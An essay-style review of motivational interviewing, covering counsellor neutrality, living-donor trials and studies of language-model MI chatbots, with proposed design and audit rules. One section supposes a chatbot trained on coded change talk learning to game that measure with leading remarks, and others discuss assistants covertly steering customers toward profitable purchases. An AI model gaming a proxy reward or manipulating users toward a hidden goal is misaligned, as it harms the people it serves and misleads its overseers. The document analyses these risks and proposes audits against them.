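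The transplant team turns away anyone who has no clear intention to donate. The sociologist Roberta Simmons developed a scale to measure the doubts of those who remain. Its seven questions, scored from 0 to 3, cover topics such as how hard the decision was and how the donor would feel on learning that they could not donate. Among 130 kidney donors, higher scores before surgery were associated with more negative attitudes to the donation a year later (r = 0.31). The scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in those attitudes, but Zuckoff and Dew say that nothing else they might have used, including the donor's distress and how the recipient fared, consistently predicts poor psychological outcomes.

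The programme consists of two telephone calls of 30 to 45 minutes, after the hospital has cleared the person to donate. In the first call, the counsellor asks how the donor came to the decision, explores reasons for and against, and goes over any doubts that showed up on the scale. The call ends with a plan, such as putting unanswered questions to the surgeon or talking to someone who has already donated. A donor who has decided not to donate plans how to withdraw. For the second call, the donor sorts a set of cards naming values, and the counsellor asks how donating or not donating fits with the most important ones.

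The counsellor stays neutral only until the donor's preference is clear, and uses the full decisional balance only with donors who turn out to be undecided. Nenkov and Gollwitzer's results are a reason to judge carefully whether a donor has decided, because balanced questions may reassure a donor who has decided but unsettle one who has not.

*Prevention of poor psychosocial outcomes in living organ donors* (2012) describes a pilot with eight people. Dew, DiMartini and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Prevention of Poor Psychosocial Outcomes in Living Kidney and Liver Donors* (2013). Of 184 prospective donors, 131 had at least some doubts, and the team assigned 113 of them to the two MI calls, two calls about healthy living, or standard care.

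Ambivalence fell most in the MI group (p = 0.050). Three months after surgery, donors in that group reported fewer physical symptoms, less fatigue, pain and anxiety, a quicker recovery, and fewer unexpected medical and family problems. They did not differ from the others in depression, feelings about the donation or the quality of their family relationships.

These are encouraging results for two telephone calls, and the calls about healthy living make it less likely that attention alone explains them. But the statistical evidence is fragile. The seven favourable p-values at three months lie between 0.016 and 0.046, while a strict correction for testing about ten outcomes would require a p-value near 0.005. Pain, fatigue and recovery time also tend to go together, so seven favourable results out of ten are less remarkable than they would be if the outcomes were independent.

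The effects also differed in timing. According to Transplant Trial Watch's appraisal of *Preventive intervention for living donor psychosocial outcomes* (Dew and Dimartini, 2013), the differences in symptoms, recovery and anxiety were absent at six weeks, while a difference in depression was present then but gone by three months. The trial scored 3 out of 5 in the appraisal on the Jadad scale, a short checklist of trial quality. That is the highest possible score without blinding, which is hardly possible when the treatment is a conversation.

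Outcomes after surgery also leave out anyone who decided not to donate. If the calls helped the most doubtful people to withdraw, the remaining donors would do better on average, even if the calls had not improved anyone's recovery. Helping those people withdraw would be a success for a neutral programme, but pain scores would not measure it. And because everyone in the trial had already agreed to donate, the counsellors probably spent much of their time strengthening that decision. The trial tests neutral questioning followed by steering towards the donor's choice, not neutral questioning by itself.

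### Judging a conversation that has no right answer

When a counsellor wants someone to drink less, researchers can measure success by counting drinks. Miller asks what they should measure when the counsellor is neutral, and points out that a client's failure to decide cannot count as success. He hopes that clients will make a choice and no longer feel ambivalent about it. Janis and Mann would add that clients should be satisfied with their choice and not regret it. In 2013, Miller found "curiously little experimental evidence" that decisional balance produces any of these outcomes.

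None of these measures is enough, because a counsellor who steers can do well on all of them. A persuasive salesperson can resolve a customer's ambivalence in minutes. People are also easily satisfied with a decision afterwards, when they tend to emphasise the advantages of whatever they chose.

Studies of kidney donors show further problems with using regret as a measure. *Psychological Impact of Living Kidney Donation*, a review of 23 studies with 2,732 donors, found very low rates of regret in questionnaires. Longer interviews showed that a donor could regret donating and still recommend it to others, perhaps because that seemed the right thing to say. Even if donors answered honestly, a trial would need many participants. If 5% of donors regretted their decision and better counselling halved that, researchers would need about 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the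 difference.

Researchers therefore need to look at how the counsellor behaved as well as how the client felt. They could count how much attention the counsellor gave each side, as with Nadia, or randomly assign clients to counsellors with different private opinions and compare what the clients decide. If 58 of one counsellor's 100 clients chose to have a child and only 42 of another's did, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 40 trials. That would be a reason to suspect that the counsellors were influencing their clients, however neutral they sounded. If the two groups made the same choices, the counsellors might still be pushing everyone in the same direction, for example by making them more cautious. To find that out, the trial would also need a group who decided without counselling.

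### Is it still motivational interviewing?

At the 2010 symposium in Stockholm, the speakers disagreed about whether a neutral counsellor is doing MI. Miller and Rollnick provisionally said no. A neutral counsellor listens as an MI counsellor does, and knows what to avoid only because of research on change talk, but in their view it is not MI unless the counsellor is working towards a change goal. Miller argued that this definition makes MI easier to explain and avoids crediting MI with what Rogers and others had already developed.

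In *Splitting Hairs or Parsing Concepts, Fuzzy Thinking or Fuzzy Categories*, Rosengren (2012) replies that no definition of MI had ever required a specific behavioural goal. Wagner points out that the textbook's second edition had a section called "When motivational interviewing is non-directive". Rosengren would rather treat MI as a matter of degree. Psychiatrists diagnose depression when a patient has enough of the listed symptoms, not necessarily all of them, and a session could likewise have more or less "MI-ness". A counsellor could then be neutral about the outcome and still do MI, aiming only to help the client resolve their ambivalence.

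This is more coherent than it may seem, because the change goal can be making a decision. If Nadia says, "I'm tired of going round in circles," that is change talk about deciding, although it favours neither option. A counsellor could encourage remarks like that and still give equal attention to her reasons for and against having a child. But this would steer her towards a decision, and at 34 she may have good reasons to wait a year.

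Miller thinks doing the right thing for the client matters more than what anyone calls it. That is surely true for the client, but the name matters a good deal to researchers, as Rosengren himself says, because they have to know what they are testing. The trials of MI tested counsellors who favoured one outcome, and the studies of decisional balance suggest that favouring neither outcome can affect undecided people quite differently. If both approaches are called MI, a clinic could offer neutral counselling based on trials in which the counsellors were steering. It could also assure clients that MI is neutral when their counsellor has a goal in mind.

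## AI systems that conduct motivational interviews

An MI counsellor decides at every turn which of the client's remarks to take up, and a computer program can make that decision too. Most recent programs that attempt MI use a large language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT, which composes replies instead of picking them from a script. *New Doc on the Block* (Karve, Calpey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies of AI systems that deliver MI. All 15 reported that the systems were feasible and that users accepted them, but only six checked whether the systems were actually practising MI.

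### Writing the steering into the prompt

The simplest way to make a language model do MI is to describe the job in a prompt, the written instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes MIBot, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and tries to move smokers towards a decision to quit. Engineers and MI clinicians read practice conversations, in which a researcher or a second copy of the model played the smoker, and rewrote the prompt to fix the problems they found. Early versions talked too much, guessed how heavily the client smoked and brought up smoking before building any rapport. The team also instructed MIBot to start planning only once the client was voicing less sustain talk.

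Other copies of GPT-4o monitor MIBot. One checks each reply for harmful content, such as a suggestion to smoke, and makes MIBot generate a new reply if it finds any. Another detects when either side moves to end the conversation, and MIBot then summarises it.

A prompt can also explicitly instruct a model to steer. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, wrote one that says "You have to be selective in summarising, to highlight change talk", and adds in the same sentence that the model should not "sound insincere by ignoring sustain talk". The model is therefore told to mention the client's objections because of how the counsellor will come across, rather than because the client may have a point. The prompt also lists more change talk and less sustain talk among the signs of success, and asks for the reply that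 will improve the chances of success. Carl Rogers apparently steered his clients without knowing it, whereas anyone who has this prompt can read the instruction to steer.

Some developers also give the model examples of counselling. Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, built CounselLLM, which talks to people who are ambivalent about eating better. It uses a small version of Meta's Llama 3, with a counsellor's persona, background on MI and healthy eating, and 20 excerpts from human counselling sessions. The team tried several versions on 27 written scenarios. The model appealed to how healthy eating would fit the client's self-image 0.37 times per reply without the excerpts and 1.52 times with them. It seems to have learned more from the examples than from the descriptions of MI.

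### One turn, step by step

A model that generates a reply directly from the client's message chooses what to do and how to word it at the same time. *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (Zeng and Nakano, 2025) separates these steps. Suppose Martin, the drinker from the earlier examples, has told the paper's system that he wants to drink less. He now types that he can't think straight most mornings, but that the bar is the only place where he relaxes.

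1. The model reads this message and the five before it, and updates its notes on the conversation. The notes consist of "frames", which are short forms that describe a goal, a problem, an experience or a plan. Martin's goal already has a frame, so the model adds a problem frame for his mornings.
2. The system searches a store of counsellors' moves, taken from five human MI sessions, for the five made in the most similar circumstances.
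3. With those five as examples, the model plans its reply. It chooses a type (question, affirmation, reflection, summary or other), the frames to refer to, and the information to look for. Here it might choose a question about the mornings that asks what harm they do.
4. The model puts the plan into words, perhaps as "What are those mornings like at work?"

The details about Martin are invented, but the steps match the real system's. Much of the steering comes from the forms. A problem frame has one field for the harm the problem does and another for how necessary it is to improve. The system asks about empty fields, and Martin's answer to a question about harm will probably be change talk. If a designer added a field for what the client enjoys about drinking, the system would ask about that too, and the conversation would be different.

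When Zeng and Nakano removed the planning step, the share of the system's sentences that broke the rules of MI by persuading or confronting the user rose from 0% to 13.7%.

### Training a model to think like a counsellor

Training, unlike prompting, changes the model itself, usually by having it imitate good examples. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Chinese models this way in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*. But a transcript doesn't include the counsellor's reasons for saying what they said.

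Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MIThinker*, had GPT-4o invent reasons for counsellors' replies. They started with 110 good sessions from a public collection of staged MI demonstrations. For each reply, GPT-4o wrote several versions of a thought that could have led to it, covering the client's beliefs, wishes, intentions, emotions and trust, and the choice of technique. The team kept a thought if it helped a model write a reply closer to the counsellor's actual one. They used the resulting 31,444 thoughts to train a small model, MIThinker, to produce similar ones. A larger model then uses MIThinker's thought to write the reply.

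The second stage of training used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a score for each and shifts towards whatever scored well. MIThinker's score rewarded thoughts for following the required format, for agreeing with GPT-4o's and for being judged reasonable by another model, but it did not take into account what the client said next.

### Three different claims

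Researchers who say that such a system works may mean that it scores well on the codes for MI, that people who talk to it voice more change talk or feel readier to change, or that people later change their behavior. The table shows which of these outcomes each study measured.

| Study | Who the system talked to | Compared with | MI codes | Speech or readiness | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
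| Jha and colleagues | Nobody; 10 models supplied replies for existing transcripts | An addiction psychiatrist | Yes | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | 190 simulated clients | Other MI systems | Yes | Simulated only | No |
| Zeng and Nakano | 192 crowdworkers | Other ways of using the same model | Yes | Yes, same day | No |
| Bak and colleagues | 26 people with doubts about changing their diet | Llama 3 without the MI prompt | Yes | Yes, same day | No |
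| Ali and colleagues | 106 smokers | No control group | Yes | Yes, one week later | Asked about quit attempts, but judged success by confidence |

None of these studies can show that an AI system changed anyone's behaviour. Most used GPT-4o or other models that are old by late 2026 standards. Newer models may well score higher on MI, but studies with the same designs still couldn't show that they changed behaviour.

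### High marks for MI

Jha and colleagues, at a psychiatric institute in Bengaluru, made the most careful comparison between language models and a human counsellor. They took 96 example conversations about alcohol or tobacco, in which a psychiatrist had written the best counsellor replies she could, and had ten language models write alternative replies. Then they tried the three best models on transcripts of 34 real sessions with patients. Two trained raters scored the results with the MITI, the code for counsellors' skill, without being told who had written each reply.

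On the real sessions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in 26 of 34 and the psychiatrist in seven. Complex reflections made up 96% of the models' reflections and 39% of the psychiatrist's. Two other psychiatrists tried to distinguish human replies from AI replies in the 96 model conversations and were right 56% of the time. They knew that two-thirds of the transcripts were AI, so they would have done better by answering "AI" every time.

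These results are less impressive than they look, because the patient's words stayed the same whatever the model wrote. Before each new reply, the model also received the psychiatrist's earlier remarks in place of its own. The psychiatrist had therefore already kept the patient talking, and the model only had to add one good sentence at a time.

The scoring also favours long replies. The psychiatrist's typical utterance in the real sessions was seven words, compared with 27 to 46 for the models. Jha and colleagues point out that a "yeah" at the right moment can be the best thing to say, but it earns no credit on the MITI. The scorers did not know who had written each reply, but one of them was the psychiatrist who had written the human side of the model conversations, so she may have recognised her own work.

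Scores can be much lower when a model has to keep a conversation going. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Oster and colleagues in which GPT-4o held 45-minute conversations with actors playing patients. The model averaged 2.5 out of 5 for the technical side of MI and 2.7 for the relational side, both below the MITI's threshold for fair competence. The study used a simpler prompt, which may explain some of the gap.

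### Models marking models

Human coding is slow, so other teams have automated it. Ali and colleagues built AutoMISC, a program that uses GPT-4o to split both sides of a conversation into utterances and label each one, with the previous five turns as context. They compared its labels with those of four people on ten of MIBot's 106 conversations. Agreement was 0.68 for the counsellor's utterances and 0.67 for the client's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

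That is good enough to be useful, and about as good as human coders often manage. By this measure, 98% of MIBot's utterances were consistent with MI, compared with 92% in a collection of good human demonstrations. But AutoMISC counted every question as consistent, while the standard rules exclude closed questions. GPT-4o also both wrote the replies and assessed them, and a model may rate replies more highly when they resemble its own. The smokers' ratings were less favorable. They gave MIBot 42 out of 50 for empathy, whereas patients in another study gave nurses 46.

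The tests of MIThinker rely on models even more. GPT-4o played the client and gave the overall marks, and in one version it also worded the counsellor's replies. That version scored between 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5 on the four MITI ratings. The same grader gave human counsellors in good sessions between 3.88 and 4.19, which is a large gap, though Yang and colleagues call the two comparable. The system's clearest advantage is speed, since it takes about five seconds per reply while the closest competing system takes 33.

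### Simulated clients who give in too easily

A simulated client is a language model that plays someone with a problem. It is cheap to run, and a bad counsellor can be tested on it without harming a real person. But language models tend to be agreeable, so even bad counsellors look good when tested this way.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, measured how serious this is. They took conversations from 83 of the human smokers who had talked to MIBot and turned them into profiles, each with reasons to quit, obstacles and possible next steps. An ordinary simulated client could see its whole profile from the start. A stricter one, Evoke-Sim, revealed at most one new item per turn, only when the counsellor asked for it, and ended the conversation if the counsellor kept pushing for a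 plan too early. Three counsellors talked to both kinds of client. One had instructions to confront and persuade, one was MIBot, and the third, MI-Evoke, was MIBot with extra help.

| Counsellor | Ordinary client commits to a next step | Evoke-Sim client commits to a next step |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 89% | 0% |
| MIBot | 94% | 23% |
| MI-Evoke | 100% | 99% |

A confrontational counsellor passed the test 89% of the time, so the test does not measure MI. The automatic marks were also unreliable. The confrontational counsellor scored 3.94 out of 5 for cultivating change talk with the ordinary client and 1.06 with the strict one. Some of that drop may be fair because the conversations differed, but the grader seems to have scored the counsellor higher for having an easy client.

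Evoke-Sim is better at separating good counsellors from bad ones, but its design partly determines the results. Zhu and colleagues programmed the client to refuse or give a reason against quitting whenever a counsellor breaks the rules of MI, which is why the confrontational counsellor failed. This response fits MI theory, but real smokers might react differently. MI-Evoke also had an advantage, because it received the signals that Evoke-Sim uses to track the client's progress.

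MIBot's 23% is more informative. It drew out 90% of the simulated smokers' obstacles to quitting but only 32% of their reasons to quit, yet it scored 4.45 for empathy. A chatbot can apparently sound like a good MI counsellor while spending most of its effort on what keeps clients from changing, rather than on their reasons to change, which MI is meant to draw out.

Neither kind of simulated client is very lifelike. The ordinary ones invented facts in 55% of turns and the Evoke-Sim clients in 47%. Real smokers talking to MIBot said something that didn't fit their profile in about 7% of turns, though their profiles came from those same conversations.

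### What real people said

Zeng and Nakano had 192 crowdworkers each talk to one of four systems for at least 20 messages. Some discussed diet, and the others discussed anything they wanted to change. The most useful comparison is with a simpler system, which had sample MI conversations in its prompt but no notes or planning step.

| | Simpler system | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Change talk per session, diet | 1.96 | 3.96 |
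| Share of it that followed advice | 79% | 3% |
| Change talk per session, any subject | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| Share of it that followed advice | 83% | 1% |

When people could choose the subject, both systems drew the same amount of change talk. The simpler system mostly gave advice that users agreed to follow, while the full system asked questions and users supplied the ideas. Excluding statements that followed advice, the simpler system drew about 0.7 per session and the full system about 3.8. Only change talk based on the user's own ideas would count as a success in MI theory, but a simple tally gives both kinds equal weight.

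Contrary to the theory, users of the simpler system reported the most motivation. Zeng and Nakano interpret this as people relying too much on AI, and cite earlier research in which people gave poor ratings to systems that made them think for themselves. They may be right, but the study can't confirm it because nobody checked later which group had changed anything. It is also possible that many of these users wanted good advice and were glad to get it.

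Bak and colleagues asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to change their diet immediately. Each person talked to CounselLLM and to plain Llama 3, in varying order, for up to ten minutes each. Their intentions rose after both conversations, but more after CounselLLM. Their knowledge and their beliefs about the risks of a poor diet hardly changed. By the last third of the conversation with CounselLLM, people were voicing no sustain talk and had made 19 statements of commitment, while with plain Llama 3 they were still making 20 statements of sustain talk.

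The comparison doesn't show whether this apparent success came from steering. Participants complained that plain Llama 3 wrote long, technical paragraphs and asked too few questions, so CounselLLM may have done better because it was brief and friendly. Researchers addressed the same problem in human counselling with spirit-only MI, which keeps the listening and removes the evoking. None of the studies here tried the equivalent for a chatbot. It would be much easier than with people, since a developer can delete the instructions about change talk and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

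Ali and colleagues followed the smokers who used MIBot for only a week, but this was the longest follow-up among these studies. They recruited the smokers online, paid them £5.50 for the session and had them rate themselves on three scales from 0 to 10.

| Rating | Before | Just after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of quitting | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Confidence of succeeding | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
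| Readiness to quit now | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The rise in confidence is the main result, and Ali and colleagues chose to measure confidence because earlier research found that it predicts quitting. For comparison, they cite a study in which human counsellors raised confidence by 2.5 points over five sessions. The change in readiness after a week was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.22), which is disappointing for a chatbot meant to move people towards a decision.

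Without a control group, some of the rise in confidence could be an artefact. Ali and colleagues picked these 106 people from 159, mostly because their confidence was low, and people chosen for a low score tend to score higher the next time anyway. Suppose the full group averaged 5, and ratings a week apart had a correlation of 0.7 (both invented figures). If the low rating that got people into the study was also their starting score, we would expect a second average of

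5 + 0.7 × (2.8 − 5) ≈ 3.5

without any conversation at all. That would account for about 0.7 of the 1.7 points. It may be no coincidence that importance and readiness, which played less part in the selection, rose much less. Ali and colleagues also acknowledge that paid participants may have given the answers they thought would get them paid. They plan a randomised trial against a simpler digital programme.

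### Whether anyone changed

As of late 2026, no completed randomised trial seems to have measured what people do after a language model gives them MI. The nearest evidence comes from chatbots for people trying to quit smoking, though their developers do not describe them as MI. *Data Augmentation Supporting a Conversational Agent Designed for Smoking Cessation Support Groups* (2025) cites a pilot trial of one called QuitBot. Among people who finished the programme, 63% had not smoked for 30 days, compared with 38.5% of a group who used a text-message service. People who finish a programme are often more determined, so this comparison probably overstates QuitBot's effect.

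An older chatbot did better than usual care in a 2022 trial in Spain by Olano-Espinosa and colleagues. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Chronic Disease Care* reports six-month abstinence rates of 26% with the chatbot and 18.8% with usual care, and notes that many participants dropped out. The difference was of borderline statistical significance.

Among 2026 trials, *Efficacy of A Virtual Agent–Based Digital Intervention (Echo App V2.0)* (Li, Zhang and colleagues) is the closest to this subject. It adds a virtual agent to the usual treatment of patients with alcohol use disorder and measures craving and relapse. Agents of this type follow prepared dialogue trees, so we cannot infer from the trial what a language model would achieve.

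Better evidence may come from a randomised trial of an MI chatbot for smokers at the University of California, San Francisco, which began in September 2025 and aims to enrol 440 people, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *Technology Assisted Motivational Interviewing*. Participants can use the chatbot for six months, and Veeva's *Technology Assisted Motivational Interviewing* adds that those who are still smoking get up to two text messages a week inviting them back. Tundra Space's *Promoting Smoking Cessation in the Community Via "Quit to Win" Contest 2026* lists a Hong Kong trial of a language-model chatbot for smokers. That trial will verify whether participants have stopped smoking, but its description does not mention MI.

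If the effects of chatbot MI are like those of human MI, they will be small, and a trial of 440 people could easily fail to detect them. But a chatbot costs so little per conversation that even a very small effect could be worth having.

### What happens if change talk becomes the target

Developers can score change talk automatically and immediately, but they have to wait months to find out whether someone has stopped smoking, so change talk is a tempting training target. The system would hold thousands of conversations, a program like AutoMISC would code what the clients said, and reinforcement learning would favour the kinds of reply that produced the highest share of change talk.

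The system could raise that share by helping Martin work out that he wants to drink less. It could also ask him more questions about his hangovers and fewer about his friends, which would raise the share without changing his motivation. Or it could learn which remarks people find awkward to contradict. If it writes, "Your daughter matters more to you than the bar," Martin will probably type "of course she does" and then go to the bar anyway. The coder would record his reply as a reason for change, and the system would learn to make similar remarks to other fathers.

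Training rewards all of these equally, and the last two are probably easier to learn than the first. The system can learn those two without intending to deceive anyone, just by repeating what scored well.

A reward for reducing sustain talk could do more damage. In studies of human counselling, sustain talk predicts how clients will do better than change talk does. A system that learned to steer clients away from talking about their doubts would remove this warning sign and leave the doubts unaddressed.

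None of the teams described here trained a system on clients' change talk, so their results do not show whether this happens in practice. MIThinker's training comes closest, but it scored the counsellor's thoughts. Other results suggest that the danger is realistic. When people could choose the subject, Zeng and Nakano's advice-giving and question-asking systems drew equal amounts of change talk, so a reward based on the amount would have scored them equally. MI-Evoke reached 99% when it was given the simulated client's signals, which shows how well a system can do on a measure it has access to, but not whether it would persuade a smoker. A system trained against the ordinary simulated clients could have learned to confront people, since confrontation worked on those clients 89% of the time.

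Change talk may help even when the person doesn't fully mean it. Bak and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Olafsson, O'Leary and Bickmore, *Coerced Change-Talk with Conversational Agents Promotes Confidence in Behavior Change*. If the title is accurate, pressing people into change talk can raise their confidence. Developers then couldn't use a rise in confidence, the measure by which MIBot's makers judged its success, to tell whether users meant what they said.

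A developer could test for the problem by training one version of a chatbot to elicit change talk, leaving another without that training, and randomly assigning smokers to the two. If the trained version elicited more change talk but its users were no more likely to pass a breath test for smoking six months later, the training would have taught it only to get people to speak in favor of quitting.

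## Setting rules for an AI system's goal-directed questions

A counsellor can end up steering a client without deciding to, but someone usually has to write a chatbot's goal into a prompt or a training reward. That person can first ask whether the chatbot should have a goal at all. The five steps below adapt the counselling practice for them, and an auditor can apply the steps in the same order to a finished system.

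| Step | What the designer writes down | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the change goal | The one change that the questions will favour, or "none" | Tested in part for AI: developers have built working systems around a stated goal |
| 2. Establish who chose it | The user, the developer or whoever pays, and who gains | Inferred from counselling |
| 3. Choose steering or neutral questions | One of the two, and what would make the system switch | Steering tested in part for AI; neutral questioning inferred |
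| 4. Tell the person which it is | A sentence about the goal and the method, shown before the first evoking question | Inferred from counselling |
| 5. Check transcripts for selective attention | Counts of questions and reflections on each side | Labelling tested for AI; using the labels to find a slant is inferred |

The evidence for step 3 is partial because the evaluations of CounselLLM and similar chatbots did not isolate the effect of the steering. They also did not compare a chatbot that stated its aim with one that didn't, which would have tested step 4.

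An instruction to "be balanced" doesn't specify what a neutral system should balance. The prompt should name the five things Miller tells neutral counsellors to balance: questions, requests to say more, affirmations, reflections and summaries.

### Four cases

| | Smoker who asks for help | Employee using a wellness assistant | Customer in an online shop | User undecided about leaving a partner |
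|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stop smoking | None until the employee names one | None, though the shop wants a sale | None |
| Who chose it | The user | The employer proposes, the employee decides | The shop would be choosing | Nobody |
| Questions | Steering | Neutral, then steering if the employee agrees | Neutral, with "buy nothing" as an option | Neutral |
| What the system tells them | That it will ask more about stopping | Who pays, what they hope for and who can read the conversation | That the shop profits, and on which products most | That it will give both options equal attention |
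| What to check | Whether it kept to the agreed goal and answered doubts | Which problems it passed over | Whether its questions follow the profit margin | Attention to each side |

Suppose Lena asks a chatbot to help her stop smoking. She chose the goal, so the chatbot is doing what she asked when it steers her toward quitting. It can begin, "I'll ask more about why you want to stop than about what you like about smoking. We can weigh up both if you'd prefer." An auditor should expect the transcript to favor quitting and should check how the chatbot handled her doubts, because sustain talk (what people say against changing) predicts what they later do better than change talk (what they say in favor of it).

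Two weeks later Lena writes that she would rather smoke only on weekends. If the chatbot's goal is still "stop smoking," it will treat this as sustain talk and try to soften it. But she may have changed her goal, and the chatbot should ask whether she has. If the chatbot's company also sells nicotine gum, getting Lena to buy it is a separate goal that her request for help with smoking doesn't cover.

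The employer's assistant is a harder case because its goal can look generous. Suppose the company wants staff to exercise more, and Omar tells the assistant that he is always tired, adding, "I'm at my desk until nine most nights." The assistant will treat his hours as an obstacle to exercise and help him find 20 minutes at lunchtime. If the goal were shorter hours, the same remark would be the best reason he has given for change, but an employer is unlikely to have written a prompt that tells the assistant to explore it.

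The assistant should therefore start without a goal, ask Omar what he would like to be different, and offer exercise as one suggestion among others. Once he picks a goal, the assistant can steer towards it. If he picks shorter hours and the employer has ruled that subject out, the assistant should tell him so, rather than lead him back to the lunchtime walk. Step 5 creates a privacy problem here, because someone has to read conversations about employees' health to check them. An outside auditor could read them and report only totals to the employer.

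In the shop, the assistant earns the company money if the customer buys a mattress. Miller and Rollnick have ruled out using MI for selling since at least 2002, as Black and Forsberg note. The assistant would not favour the purchase if the shop gained nothing from it.

The assistant can still ask how big the bed is and whether the customer's back hurts, because it needs to know. It shouldn't ask "What would it mean to you to finally sleep well?", because the answer would help it sell a mattress but not choose one. The shop can still recommend a mattress openly. A customer who reads "We think this one is worth the extra £300, and we earn more on it" knows what the claim is and who is making it, and can dispute it. Disclosing the profit would not make the question about sleeping well acceptable, since the shop would still be using customers' own words to sell them something, and they may pay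 before they have had time to reconsider.

Ellen can't decide whether to leave her partner. A steering question would be, "What would you be free to do if you left?" It is open and sympathetic and contains nothing false, but the natural answer is a reason to leave. A balanced pair of questions would differ only in the option they name, such as "What would you hope for if you left?" and "What would you hope for if you stayed?"

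A chatbot can put both questions in one message and let Ellen answer whichever she likes, which is awkward to do aloud. One still has to come first, so the developer can have the system pick the order at random, and any effect of order will at least even out across users. The system should also accept that Ellen may not want to decide this month. If she writes that she is afraid of her partner, her safety comes first, as it does for Miller, and the system should tell her directly where she can get help rather than try to draw the idea out of her.

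### Counting what the system takes up

An auditor can test a system that is supposed to be neutral by dividing the number of reflections it offered on each side by the number of reasons the user gave on that side. The figures for Ellen's conversation are invented.

| | For leaving | For staying |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons Ellen voiced | 12 | 10 |
| Reflections the system offered | 9 | 3 |
| Reflections per reason | 9/12 = 0.75 | 3/10 = 0.30 |

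Ellen gave almost as many reasons for staying as for leaving, but heard her reasons for leaving repeated two and a half times as often. The number of repetitions on each side should be divided by the number of reasons the person gave on that side. Otherwise, a system that repeated both kinds of reason at the same rate would look biased when someone gave mostly one kind.

One conversation is weak evidence of a slant, because a system that picked 12 of Ellen's 22 reasons at random would produce a gap at least this unlikely about one time in 12. Counting across many conversations is far more sensitive, and can detect a slant too small for a supervisor to notice by listening to recordings. With 10,000 conversations, each containing ten reasons on each side, the auditor has 100,000 reasons per side. If the system reflected 51% of one kind and 50% of the other, the gap would be about four and a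 half times its standard error, assuming that the remarks are independent.

The measure misses anything the system did before Ellen gave a reason. Suppose the system had asked eight questions about leaving and none about staying. Ellen might then have given 16 reasons to leave and 4 to stay. If the system reflected 12 of the 16 and 3 of the 4, it would score 0.75 on both sides and pass. The auditor therefore also has to count the questions and check what the summaries include. Even then, the counts can't show whether any of this affected Ellen's decision.

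The labels can also be wrong, because those from programs like AutoMISC do not always match those from human coders. Random mistakes mostly make a real slant harder to see, but a program that detects reasons to leave more easily than reasons to stay could hide a slant or make one appear where none exists. People should recheck a sample of the labels from each side separately.

Developers can also run a test that is impossible with a human counsellor, who can't repeat a conversation exactly or forget in between who is paying. They can send the same message from the same imaginary customer to the shop's assistant 200 times, half of them with the profit margins deleted from its instructions. If the assistant asks more about comfort and less about price when it has the margins, the margins are causing the difference.

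### Where an AI system differs from a counsellor

A client who thinks a psychologist has manipulated them can usually complain to a licensing board, and a trainee's supervisor may hear a recording of the session before the client notices anything wrong. A chatbot has no licence to lose, and although its developer may review its work, the developer may also have an interest in the sale the chatbot was trying to make.

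A company may set the goal of an AI system's questions without the user knowing. Unlike a smoker in a clinic, someone who opens a general assistant inside a shop's app may not know that the shop has written instructions for it. The companies that make the models usually let the shop keep those instructions private.

An AI system's memory is a less obvious difference, since counsellors remember their clients too. But a client knows what they told the counsellor, and told it for the purpose of counselling. Martin, the drinker who missed his daughter's school play, might ask an assistant in March to help him write her an apology. If he returns in June for advice about a gym membership, the assistant could ask him what kind of father he wants to be. The question would work because of something he said for another reason, and he may not connect the two.

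The number of conversations matters most. Suppose a slant in the questions changes one decision in 200. A counsellor who has 1,000 sessions a year would change five decisions, and a colleague with the opposite opinion might change five the other way. An assistant with a million conversations would change 5,000, all in the same direction. Black and Forsberg point out that the risk of manipulating people who do not want preventive HIV medication depends on how widely the local population accepts it. A company that uses one prompt in 30 countries takes that risk in each of them, probably without checking how large it is.

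In other respects an AI system is easier to supervise than a person. An auditor can read its prompt and check every transcript rather than just a 20-minute sample. A developer can make the system display its aim at the start of every conversation, and a correction reaches all users at once.

These advantages depend on access to the prompt and the transcripts. The developer has both, but the user, and often the regulator, has neither. Reading the prompt also won't reveal a slant that came from training. A company that has rewarded its model for eliciting change talk could give it a prompt of a single harmless line.

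### Whether questions persuade, and whether disclosure helps

Experiments on political persuasion offer some evidence on whether an AI system moves people more by asking or by arguing. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models that were trying to change their minds. Some models were told to use deep canvassing, in which a campaigner asks about a voter's own experiences and listens without judging, much as an MI counsellor would. These models persuaded people less than models simply told to be persuasive. The most persuasive strategy was to supply as much factual evidence as possible.

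This fits Zeng and Nakano's finding that users reported more motivation after advice than after questions. A designer who worries only about clever questions may therefore be guarding against the weaker influence. But results about political opinions may not apply to a decision about one's own marriage. Ellen has more information about her partner than any model has, so facts are less useful for swaying her, and what she hears herself say may influence her more. People also recognise an argument as an attempt to persuade more easily than a question, so questions could still be the greater worry if their influence is weaker but goes unnoticed.

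*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) tested disclosure with about 1,600 Americans, who each read a message about a policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The message shifted their views by about the same amount in each case.

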